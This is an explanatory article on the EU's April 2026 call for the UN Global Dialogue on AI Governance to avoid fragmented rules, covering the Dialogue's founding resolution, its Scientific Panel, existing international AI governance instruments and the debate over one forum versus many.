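# The EU's call for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance to avoid fragmented rules

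## The UN Global Dialogue and how it was set up

On 8 April 2026 the European Union's delegation to the United Nations spoke at an informal UN General Assembly consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum due to hold its first session in Geneva that July. In the *EU Statement* (2026), the EU and its member states urged the organisers to avoid "further fragmentation" of international AI governance. They also wanted the Dialogue to bring coherence to existing initiatives.

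The Global Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting about how to govern artificial intelligence. It is multistakeholder, meaning that companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. It cannot make law. A separate Scientific Panel of 40 experts supplies it with evidence. World leaders promised both bodies in September 2024, and the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, set them up in August 2025.

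### Fragmentation and the terms around it

Fragmentation means that many forums, laws or standards cover the same AI questions without fitting together. People use the word for two different complaints, one about forums and the other about rules. The concept note for the Dialogue's launch, the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes international cooperation as "fragmented and siloed", with 118 countries absent from every prominent initiative on AI governance. The Brussels Times' report on the April statement, *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*, paraphrases the EU as wanting to keep rules from splitting into "competing systems". The EU did not use those words but referred to "the international AI governance landscape", which is broad enough for both complaints.

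Interoperability, mutual recognition and harmonisation are all remedies for fragmentation, and they are easy to mix up. Suppose a company sells its electric kettles in two countries, each with its own safety test and forms. Under fragmentation, the company pays for everything twice, even where the two tests measure the same thing. With interoperability, the second country's inspectors accept the first country's laboratory results and test only what the first laboratory left out. The rules still differ, but work done under one set counts under the other. Under mutual recognition, the two governments sign an agreement to accept each other's certificates, so the kettle needs no second test. Harmonisation changes the rules so that both countries have the same safety standard.

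Harmonisation and mutual recognition can each exist without the other. Two countries may write identical rules and still insist on doing their own testing, or keep different rules and accept each other's certificates. The same applies to AI, with a hiring program in place of the kettle and a risk assessment in place of the safety test. A government can support interoperability without promising to change its own AI law, which partly explains why the word appears so often in UN texts.

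### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The idea for the Dialogue came from the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that reported in September 2024. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the proposal developed. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, modeled on existing bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Later that month, at the Summit of the Future in New York, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration whose annex is the *Global Digital Compact*.

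Most of the Compact concerns subjects other than AI, such as internet access, data and online safety. The last of its five objectives commits states to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". Its practical commitments were to establish the Scientific Panel and start the Dialogue. States had not yet agreed who would sit on the Panel, who would choose its members, or what the Dialogue could discuss.

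Negotiating those details took most of a year. The President of the General Assembly put Spain and Costa Rica in charge of the talks in a letter of 8 November 2024, and the two countries' ambassadors wrote to all members on 2 December, according to the United Nations (2024). According to CSIS, many developing countries stressed sovereignty and wanted states to help shape the Panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit.

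The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Its procedure for choosing the Panel is a compromise between the camps. The Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria and proposes 40 names, giving "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments, and the Assembly then appoints the members.

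### What the resolution covers

Paragraph 4 lists seven subjects for the Dialogue. The United Nations later proposed four thematic clusters for the 2026 session. Each cluster is a group of subjects with its own discussion.

| Paragraph | Subject in resolution 79/325 | Proposed cluster for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 4(b) | Gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, computing power and skills | Bridging AI divides |
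| 4(c) | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI opportunities and implications |
| 4(d) | Interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 4(e) | Human rights in the field of AI | Human rights |
| 4(f) | Transparency, accountability and human oversight that comply with international law | Human rights |
| 4(g) | Open-source software, open data and open AI models | Bridging AI divides |

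The EU's April request rests on paragraph 4(d), one of seven items in a list. The sentence introducing that list ties the whole Dialogue to two development aims: the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030) and closing digital divides within and between countries. A delegation that cares mainly about computing power for poorer countries therefore has at least as good a case for putting its priority on the agenda as one that cares about compatible rules.

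The resolution limits itself, the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, points out that this limit is awkward because much AI is dual-use. The same system can serve a hospital or an army, and the resolution gives no method for separating the two uses.

Each session lasts up to two days and takes place alongside an existing UN event. It has a plenary with a segment for ministers and other high-level officials, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary. This summary is the only outcome the resolution provides for from the 2026 session. Governments do not negotiate its wording, and it is not binding.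 The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but sets locations for only two sessions, Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. States will then review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and may decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Between its launch and the review, the Dialogue has at most four days of regular meetings. It has no budget of its own. The Secretariat must support it from existing resources, and the resolution invites states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

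Chatham House concluded that the new bodies would be "mostly powerless", which is hard to dispute as a description of their legal authority. Nothing in the resolution lets the Dialogue instruct another organisation or require a state to change a law. In the same commentary, Chatham House argued that norms without legal force can still matter, and that holding the sessions beside existing summits would reduce duplication. But the Dialogue could easily add to the duplication itself, since it is a new forum with no authority over the many older ones. The EU's word "further" makes most sense in that context.

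### The launch of 25 September 2025

The Assembly launched the Dialogue at a three-hour meeting in New York during its annual gathering of world leaders. Individual delegations had three minutes to speak and speakers for groups of states had five, after which the microphone cut off automatically. Non-governmental speakers were interspersed among the government speakers.

At the meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres gave the Dialogue three goals: safe and trustworthy AI systems, interoperability between governance regimes, and open innovation. He described interoperability as "aligning rules, reducing barriers and boosting economic cooperation". Aligning rules is closer to harmonisation than paragraph 4(d), which mentions only interoperable and compatible approaches. He also said the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD (whose members are mostly rich economies), the G7 and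 regional organisations, and would offer "an inclusive, stable home" for coordination.

Baiba Braže, Latvia's foreign minister, spoke for the EU. In the European Union's *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she welcomed both new bodies and called the UN "an appropriate forum" for the global effects of new technologies. Her statement already outlined much of the EU's April 2026 position. She asked for all relevant UN entities to be involved "to ensure coherence and prevent duplication of efforts", though her concern then was coherence within the UN system. She also offered to share the EU's experience of governing AI through the AI Act, a binding law that sets duties according to the risk of each use.

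The United States stayed away from the launch. It had given its view the day before, at a Security Council debate on AI and international security. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Kratsios argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". He said a good outcome depends on free citizens, sovereign nations and "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", so he objected to management by international bodies but left room for governments to cooperate directly.

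CSIS connects this with the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to the plan, many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing Chinese influence. Washington planned instead to export American AI technology together with American standards and governance models. If enough countries bought the technology, national rules would also become more alike, through the market and on American terms.

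China took nearly the opposite line. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, vice foreign minister Ma (2025) supported the UN as "the main channel in global AI governance" and insisted that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". He wanted countries to coordinate rules and technical standards more closely, leading gradually to a global framework based on broad consensus. He also promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in July 2025, and looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between it and the Dialogue. CSIS reads China's support as an attempt to weaken American leadership and gain influence while Washington withdraws. That may well be right, but the argument about wealthy nations also had wide support outside China. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main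 bloc of developing countries, asked for meaningful steps to address the gaps in AI infrastructure and skills.

Two American companies, Microsoft and Meta, attended although the US government did not. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about private investment in infrastructure for countries that lack it. Meta encouraged other countries to follow the American action plan. CSIS wrote that the absence of the leading AI power "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance". The absence is particularly serious for efforts to make rules compatible, because any scheme without the United States excludes the home jurisdiction of companies whose products the other rules are meant to cover.

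### The co-chairs and the Scientific Panel

The Assembly's President appointed Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, as the co-chairs for 2026 (United Nations, *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs*, 31 October 2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a few months longer to set up. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. Their main task is to produce an annual report that pulls together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Resolution 79/325 requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe what researchers know about a policy's effects but cannot recommend that governments adopt it. The Panel may also issue shorter thematic briefs, set up working groups and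 consult outside experts. Its co-chairs answer questions from the Assembly up to twice a year. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats. When the Secretary-General's list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

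The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created both bodies pass without a vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a senior role at a state-owned bank. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and fifteen other countries, including Ukraine, asked the Panel's members to uphold its independence. Britain wanted the Panel to publish its working procedures, including how it would handle disagreements between members. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

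The members' term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, but the Panel is not guaranteed to last that long because the Compact will be reviewed before the term ends. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the 19 women and 21 men elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs, according to the United Nations. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva session opened, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

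### How the EU speaks at the UN

The EU cannot be a member of the United Nations because it is not a state. The EU's predecessor, the European Economic Community, became an observer in the General Assembly in 1974. For decades afterwards, diplomats from whichever country held the rotating presidency usually spoke for the bloc. The Treaty of Lisbon gave that job to the EU's own representatives, who then needed a way to be heard in an assembly designed for states.

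The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 65/276, *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, on 3 May 2011 by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions. The resolution lets EU representatives speak among representatives of major groups, join the annual general debate, circulate documents and reply once per agenda item when another speaker addresses the EU's position. They may propose amendments orally, but the Assembly votes on these only if a member state asks. The EU sits with the observers and cannot vote, co-sponsor resolutions or put forward candidates. Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, considered even this "a major breakthrough" at the UN, where national sovereignty counts for so much.

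These limits matter less in practice. The EU's 27 member states each keep their own vote, and two of them held important posts in this process. Spain helped lead the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and Estonia's ambassador was one of the two co-chairs to whom the EU addressed its April statement. Member states also sometimes speak for the EU. A Latvian minister read its text in September 2025 and a Cypriot diplomat did so in February 2026, while the EU's own delegation spoke in April.

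The April meeting was an informal consultation, which the UN uses to collect views before anyone settles a plan. Delegations comment on a draft and the organisers revise it, without a vote. López and Tammsaar had prepared a draft note on the Dialogue's themes and structure, and governments and other stakeholders could send written comments until 30 April, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported. Because there was no vote, the EU could take part on much the same footing as a state, but neither the EU nor any state could oblige the co-chairs to follow its advice.

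## The AI rules and forums that already existed

In its April statement, the EU asked the Dialogue to bring coherence to "existing international initiatives on AI" but did not name any. At another consultation in New York on 14 May 2026, it listed UN bodies such as UNESCO (the education, science and culture agency) and the ITU (the telecommunications agency). Outside the UN, it named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the series of AI summits. It did not mention the international network of AI safety and security institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems, though the network deals with many of the same problems.

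The EU belongs to the Global Partnership and the network of institutes, takes part in the G7, and has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. In calling for coherence, it was therefore partly asking a forum of 193 states to build on texts that Europeans had helped to write.

### Principles and voluntary codes

The oldest of the major texts is the OECD's 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the OECD AI Principles. According to the OECD, it consists of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. Under these broad principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights, and be transparent, secure and accountable. The recommendations cover matters such as research funding, training and international cooperation. Several countries outside the OECD have also signed up. Governments that adhere to the text should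 follow it, but it creates no system of oversight, according to *AI Watch*, JD Supra's legal guide to AI rules.

The OECD Principles have had a lot of influence even without enforcement. The G20 drew on them for its own AI principles in 2019. At a session of the Geneva Dialogue on 7 July 2026 (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*), the Japanese government adviser Yoichi Iida said Japan had used the OECD Principles to write its national guidelines and AI law. The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act also closely follows the OECD's.

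The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a separate body for practical projects and merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. According to the OECD, it had 44 member countries at the merger and grew to 46 when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Ministers sit on its Council with representatives of business, trade unions and civil society, while a Plenary that meets twice a year handles most of the work, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. In the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026), ministers said they wanted more members, but "on the basis of shared values". That condition makes agreement easier but means the Partnership, which does not include China, is unlikely ever to include every country.

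UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has much wider support. The 193 countries that were then members adopted it in November 2021. It covers subjects from education to the environment, opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and calls for governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems. UNESCO also helps countries review how ready they are to govern AI. None of this is legally binding. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

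The Hiroshima Process deals with the companies that build the most advanced systems. The G7 countries started it in May 2023 and published an 11-point code of conduct that October. Companies that follow the code agree to assess and reduce the risks of their systems and to publish information about how they do so. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a standard set of questions and the OECD publishes the answers. An updated version followed in May 2026. Companies choose whether to take part, and no regulator checks what they write. In its May statement the European Union argued that trust cannot rest on "self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone", and the Hiroshima reports involve both.

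### The treaty, the summits and the testing network

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. Governments that ratify it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also have procedures for assessing risks and give people a way to seek remedies. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks by other means. The treaty does not cover national defence.

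Countries outside Europe can join the convention, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. A country that signs is not bound until it ratifies. The convention also needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it could take effect.

The AI summits are looser, with each host setting the agenda. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Later summits took place in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. According to the Hariri Foundation, the political argument moved between Bletchley and New Delhi from safety to who has access to computing power, data and skills.

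The International AI Safety Report, a review of research that governments commissioned at Bletchley, is probably the most durable product of the summits. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, which duplicates work by reviewing much of the same research. His role in both should at least keep each group aware of what the other is doing.

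The network of institutes started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its members run joint tests of AI systems and compare their methods. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Instrument or forum | Who belongs | Binding? | What it involves | Position in 2026 |
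|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | OECD members and other adherents | No | Five principles and five recommendations to governments | Still a common basis for national and G7 texts |
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | 46 countries and the EU | No | Joint projects and policy work | Part of the OECD; two new members in February |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | UNESCO's member states | No | Ethical standards, impact assessments, readiness reviews | United States due to leave UNESCO at the end of the year |
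| Hiroshima Process (2023) | The G7; companies volunteer | No | Code of conduct and published company reports | Reporting framework updated in May |
| AI summits (from 2023) | Countries that attend or endorse each text | No | Declarations and voluntary pledges | New Delhi summit in February |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Council of Europe members and other countries | Yes, after ratification | Human rights duties, risk assessment, remedies | Open for signature and ratification |
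| Network of institutes (2024) | Ten founding members | No | Joint testing and shared methods | Working under its new name |

Among regional bodies, the African Union has had a continental AI strategy since July 2024, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has published AI guidance for its members.

### Three problems with the same name

Complaints about fragmentation concern forums, laws, and technical standards and terms. These three problems have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

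Many forums already dealt with AI, even inside the UN. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the advisory body that proposed the Dialogue, lists 27 documents from the UN and related organisations that may apply to AI and 29 more that deal with it specifically. No overall strategy connects them. Every extra forum needs delegates, preparation and travel, which a large foreign ministry can provide more easily than a small one.

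Differences between laws are a problem mainly for companies and the regulators who supervise them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns that national approaches, which range from light guidance to binding law, could become a patchwork of incompatible rules. "Incompatible" is often too strong a word, because much of what people call conflict is extra work. If one country requires a safety test and another does not, a company can obey both by doing the test. Laws conflict only when following one means breaking another, for example if one country orders a company to keep users' records and another orders it to delete them.

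The trouble with standards starts with vocabulary. The United Nations advisory body counted AI standards from the main international standards organisations and found 3 in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. It also found that those organisations had no agreed definitions of common terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, gave an example at the July session in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that in the standards of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, transparency means being able to explain a model, while under the AI Act it means supplying evidence such as system logs. (The Act actually puts logs under record-keeping, so matching the two texts is even harder than he suggested.)

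CEIMIA's *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a policy brief from a Montreal centre that supports the Global Partnership, warns that standards could become irreconcilable and that fixing them later would be costly. The Dialogue can help more with this problem than with the other two, because it can bring together people who use the same words differently.

### The 118 countries and the 40 types of instrument

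The most widely quoted number in this debate comes from the advisory body's 2024 report. The United Nations experts chose seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
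- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

By their count, 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none, 44 had joined one or two, and 31 had joined three or more. Belonging to the EU or the African Union did not count as joining. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one was in the eastern European group, and none was in the group of western European and similar states.

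The count depends on which initiatives were included. The seven countries that the report lists as having joined all seven initiatives are the G7 members, and no other country could have joined them all because one was a G7 statement. More importantly, the experts left out UNESCO's Recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI, as they explain in a footnote. If they had included UNESCO's Recommendation, the number of countries with no involvement would have fallen almost to zero.

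So the count is good evidence that most developing countries were outside the smaller clubs where much of the early work took place, but not that 118 countries had no part in any international agreement on AI. Later writers often miss this distinction. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from New York University, write that 118 countries "remain excluded" from existing international initiatives. "Excluded" is also debatable, since countries outside the original groups can sign up to the OECD Principles and the Council of Europe convention. The advisory body knew this, but doubted that enough countries would do so quickly enough.

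The number is also becoming dated, because the sample ends in mid-2024. The Global Partnership's two new members, Saudi Arabia and Malta, do not change the number, because Saudi Arabia was already in the G20 and Malta is in the western European group, which had no absentees.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the second, newer figure of more than 40 types of governance instrument, which it describes as fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level. Their effectiveness in practice is rarely measured. Some have no measurement tools, and others record only inputs, such as money spent or courses held. The Panel took the figure from a database of risk-reduction measures compiled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the criticism of measurement from an international index of AI governance. It did not test the instruments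 itself.

A "type" here is a kind of tool, such as a code of ethics, a technical standard or a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial of a new product), so 40 types can include thousands of initiatives. UN News (2026) reported instead that "more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines" exist, which is a different claim and far too low. The advisory body had already referred to hundreds of frameworks and guides in 2024, and Camelli and de Mooij give a total of 2,220 governance initiatives as of November 2025.

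The Panel also called the existing forums for governments, scientists and AI developers "thematic, partial and ad hoc". These forums include the summits, the OECD partnership and the network of institutes. The Panel described a UN platform that would work alongside them as "one promising option". The Panel is itself a UN body, so its view is not fully independent, but its description of the older forums is fair.

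### The case against fragmentation

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, described four harms of fragmented rules at the same July session, according to the UN transcript. Developers can move to countries with weaker oversight, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. Responsibility can disappear when an AI system passes through several countries. Complying with many sets of rules is costly, especially for small companies and developers in poor countries. And weaker states may have to choose between adopting a powerful country's framework, which may not suit them, and losing access to trade, data and investment.

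Gill gave no examples or figures, and the four harms do not all have the same support.

Companies could plausibly engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving to countries with weaker AI rules, but moving would not necessarily free them from stricter ones. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based. Preventing arbitrage would take a shared minimum standard. Interoperability would not be enough, because two sets of rules can be compatible even if one is much weaker.

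Accountability is a problem when, for example, one company trains a medical AI tool in the United States, another adapts it in India, and a hospital uses it in Kenya. If the tool harms a patient, it may be unclear whose law applies. Similar laws would help, but the three countries would still need to settle which court hears the case and how that court gets evidence from abroad.

The most direct testimony is about the cost of compliance. Ahmed told the session that Infosys has to deal with AI rules in many countries on top of data protection and financial technology laws. His company would clearly benefit from cheaper compliance, and he gave no figure for the cost. Still, nobody defends duplicated paperwork, and its cost falls hardest on firms that cannot spread it over many customers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that common evaluation methods would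 let developers show they comply in several places without paying for certification each time.

Dependency is the most serious of the four for many governments at the UN, but it is not a clear argument for a single system. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, told the session that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Countries with that much capacity also influence which risks get measured and which tests count. She wanted systems that can compare evidence, but warned against uniform rules for countries with very different starting points. A single global rulebook written mainly by the strongest countries would preserve the dependency and make it harder to avoid.

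The United Nations advisory body also argued in its report that a small group seeking compatible rules or worldwide safety standards will struggle to get them if most countries had no say. It accepted that selective groups were understandable at an early stage, when governments were still experimenting.

### The case for several forums

Some scholars think having many forums is an advantage. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such a fast-changing technology. It argues for a network of separate efforts that can react quickly and draw on different kinds of expertise.

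In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed centralised against fragmented governance, using the history of environmental, trade and security agreements. A central body has more political weight and avoids duplicated work, but it can be slow. It also faces a trade-off between breadth and depth, because rules that nearly every country will accept are often weak. Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate bodies began to organise themselves.

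Governments and international forums have coordinated their AI rules to some extent without a central authority. The Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD, and the G20, the G7 and Japan all built on the OECD's AI Principles instead of starting again. But this happened mostly among countries that already cooperated closely, which made it easier.

There is good evidence that smaller forums can act faster than the UN. The G7 produced its code of conduct about five months after starting the Hiroshima Process, while the UN held the first session of the Dialogue 22 months after promising it in September 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, since seven governments were writing a voluntary code and the UN needed the consent of nearly all its members. But needing fewer governments to agree is also the advantage of a small group. Even Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, accept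 that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards.

Having several forums also helps when a country objects to one of them. The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch and voted against the Panel's members, but it is still in the OECD and the G7. If the Dialogue were the only place to discuss AI, US objections to it would do much more damage.

Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge a "regime complex", a term Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. Robert Keohane and Victor applied it to climate change in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that a loose set of institutions could be more flexible and adaptable than one comprehensive agreement, which governments had tried and failed to reach. They thought only some such sets would work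 well, and proposed criteria for judging them, including coherence, accountability and fairness.

Camelli and de Mooij draw the opposite lesson from climate policy, writing that complex fields such as climate, migration and health advanced only when governments gathered scattered initiatives into a single framework. The 2015 Paris climate agreement gives some support to each side, because it put nearly every country in one framework but let each set its own target. This approach is closer to interoperability than to harmonisation, which suggests that the choice is not simply between one forum and many.

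Unequal power between states is a harder problem for those who defend having many forums. *The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007) argues that fragmented international law tends to favour strong states, which can take an issue to whichever forum suits them, while weaker states find it difficult to form lasting alliances across many separate negotiations. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and other rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN agency into trade talks, where they had more leverage. Developing countries later used the World Health Organization to press their own case on access to medicines, so weaker states can use the tactic too, but it takes staff and money. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) observes that only a few states participate continuously in the main AI forums, despite the number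 of forums. The other states have not gained influence from having more of them.

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a July 2026 expert discussion agreed that AI governance needs deliberate mapping and coordination. Chatham House supports small coalitions because they can avoid gridlock, but warns that they could cause further fragmentation if governments handle them badly. This is a practical concern because there are rival groupings, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-led Pax Silica.

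The claim that many forums allow useful experiments has the least evidence behind it. Trying different rules in different places is valuable only if somebody compares the results, and the United Nations Panel found that this rarely happens. It described the evidence on whether governance instruments work as "thin" and plans a separate brief on this. Until there is better evidence, governments can choose between approaches based on cost, speed or principle, but they cannot say with much confidence which rules make AI safer.

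## What the EU said on 8 April 2026

The EU was commenting on a week-old draft programme. The co-chairs, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, published it on 1 April, according to Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter to them from 32 civil society organisations. The co-chairs had held a first informal consultation with governments on 13 January 2026 and sent out a roadmap for further meetings on 28 February. They also met other stakeholders in New Delhi in February and invited them to an online meeting on 18 March, according to the University of Strathclyde's *United Nations Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

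The meeting on 8 April was the second informal consultation for governments. The EU's delegation spoke to the co-chairs and other diplomats at a working meeting, although the Brussels Times wrote that the EU "told the UN General Assembly" what it wanted, which could suggest a speech in a plenary debate. The delegation called its remarks a brief outline and promised a written submission by the end of the month.

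### The four principles and "further fragmentation"

The EU said its objectives centred on "synergy, universality, inclusivity, and the primacy of international law". It did not define these principles, but the rest of the speech shows roughly what it meant by them.

Synergy means that the Dialogue should help existing initiatives support one another. Universality refers to the UN's membership, which includes every country, unlike that of the G7 or the OECD. Inclusivity extends the discussion beyond governments to companies, researchers and civil society. The primacy of international law means that governments should start from their existing legal obligations, above all on human rights, when making AI policy. The European Union put this more plainly in May, when it called for "a baseline of shared binding principles and guardrails" that countries with different AI rules could all refer to.

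Much of the EU's advice on the programme concerned the difficulty of making a two-day meeting both universal and inclusive. Hearing from 193 governments leaves few hours for anyone else.

In the central sentence of its speech, the EU said that, for the Dialogue to add value, it is "of utmost importance to avoid further fragmentation". The word "further" implies that AI governance is already fragmented, as the United Nations had said in September 2025. The Brussels Times left out this point when it reported that the EU wanted to avoid "splitting international rules on artificial intelligence into competing systems", which suggests that a single set of rules exists. The EU asked for the Dialogue to bring some coherence to existing AI governance without fragmenting it further.

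Few at the UN would have objected to the EU's call to avoid fragmented rules. The co-chairs had already written in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* that the Dialogue could promote "greater coherence, interoperability and mutual understanding" among existing processes, "where feasible". Tammsaar told reporters in Geneva that the Dialogue was meant to find synergies and avoid duplicating existing work, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

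CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies and a critic of heavy regulation, also warned that "growing policy fragmentation" could cut countries off from AI services. But it wanted governments to align only their high-level principles, and it opposed "prescriptive or centralized governance frameworks". The EU has a detailed and binding AI law, so the two shared a concern about fragmentation but hoped for rather different outcomes. The EU did not say which initiative should change to fit the others, and broad agreement was easy as long as nobody did.

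### What the Dialogue should discuss

The EU suggested organising the discussions around how AI can serve the public interest. This theme would cover carrying out the Global Digital Compact, meeting the Sustainable Development Goals, closing digital divides and protecting human rights. United Nations members had already promised in the Compact to "govern artificial intelligence in the public interest". The theme is easy to accept because almost any subject fits it, but for the same reason it gives little help in choosing between subjects.

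The EU wanted the Dialogue to build capacity by improving UN members' understanding of AI through shared knowledge and experience, with particular benefit to developing countries. The EU did not mention money, although exchanging experiences will not give a government the computing power and data centres it lacks. The Group of 77 (2026), speaking at the same meeting through Uruguay, also wanted to build capacity, but it asked for more attention to financing, including a proposed Global Fund on AI, and for help with the travel costs of delegates from developing countries.

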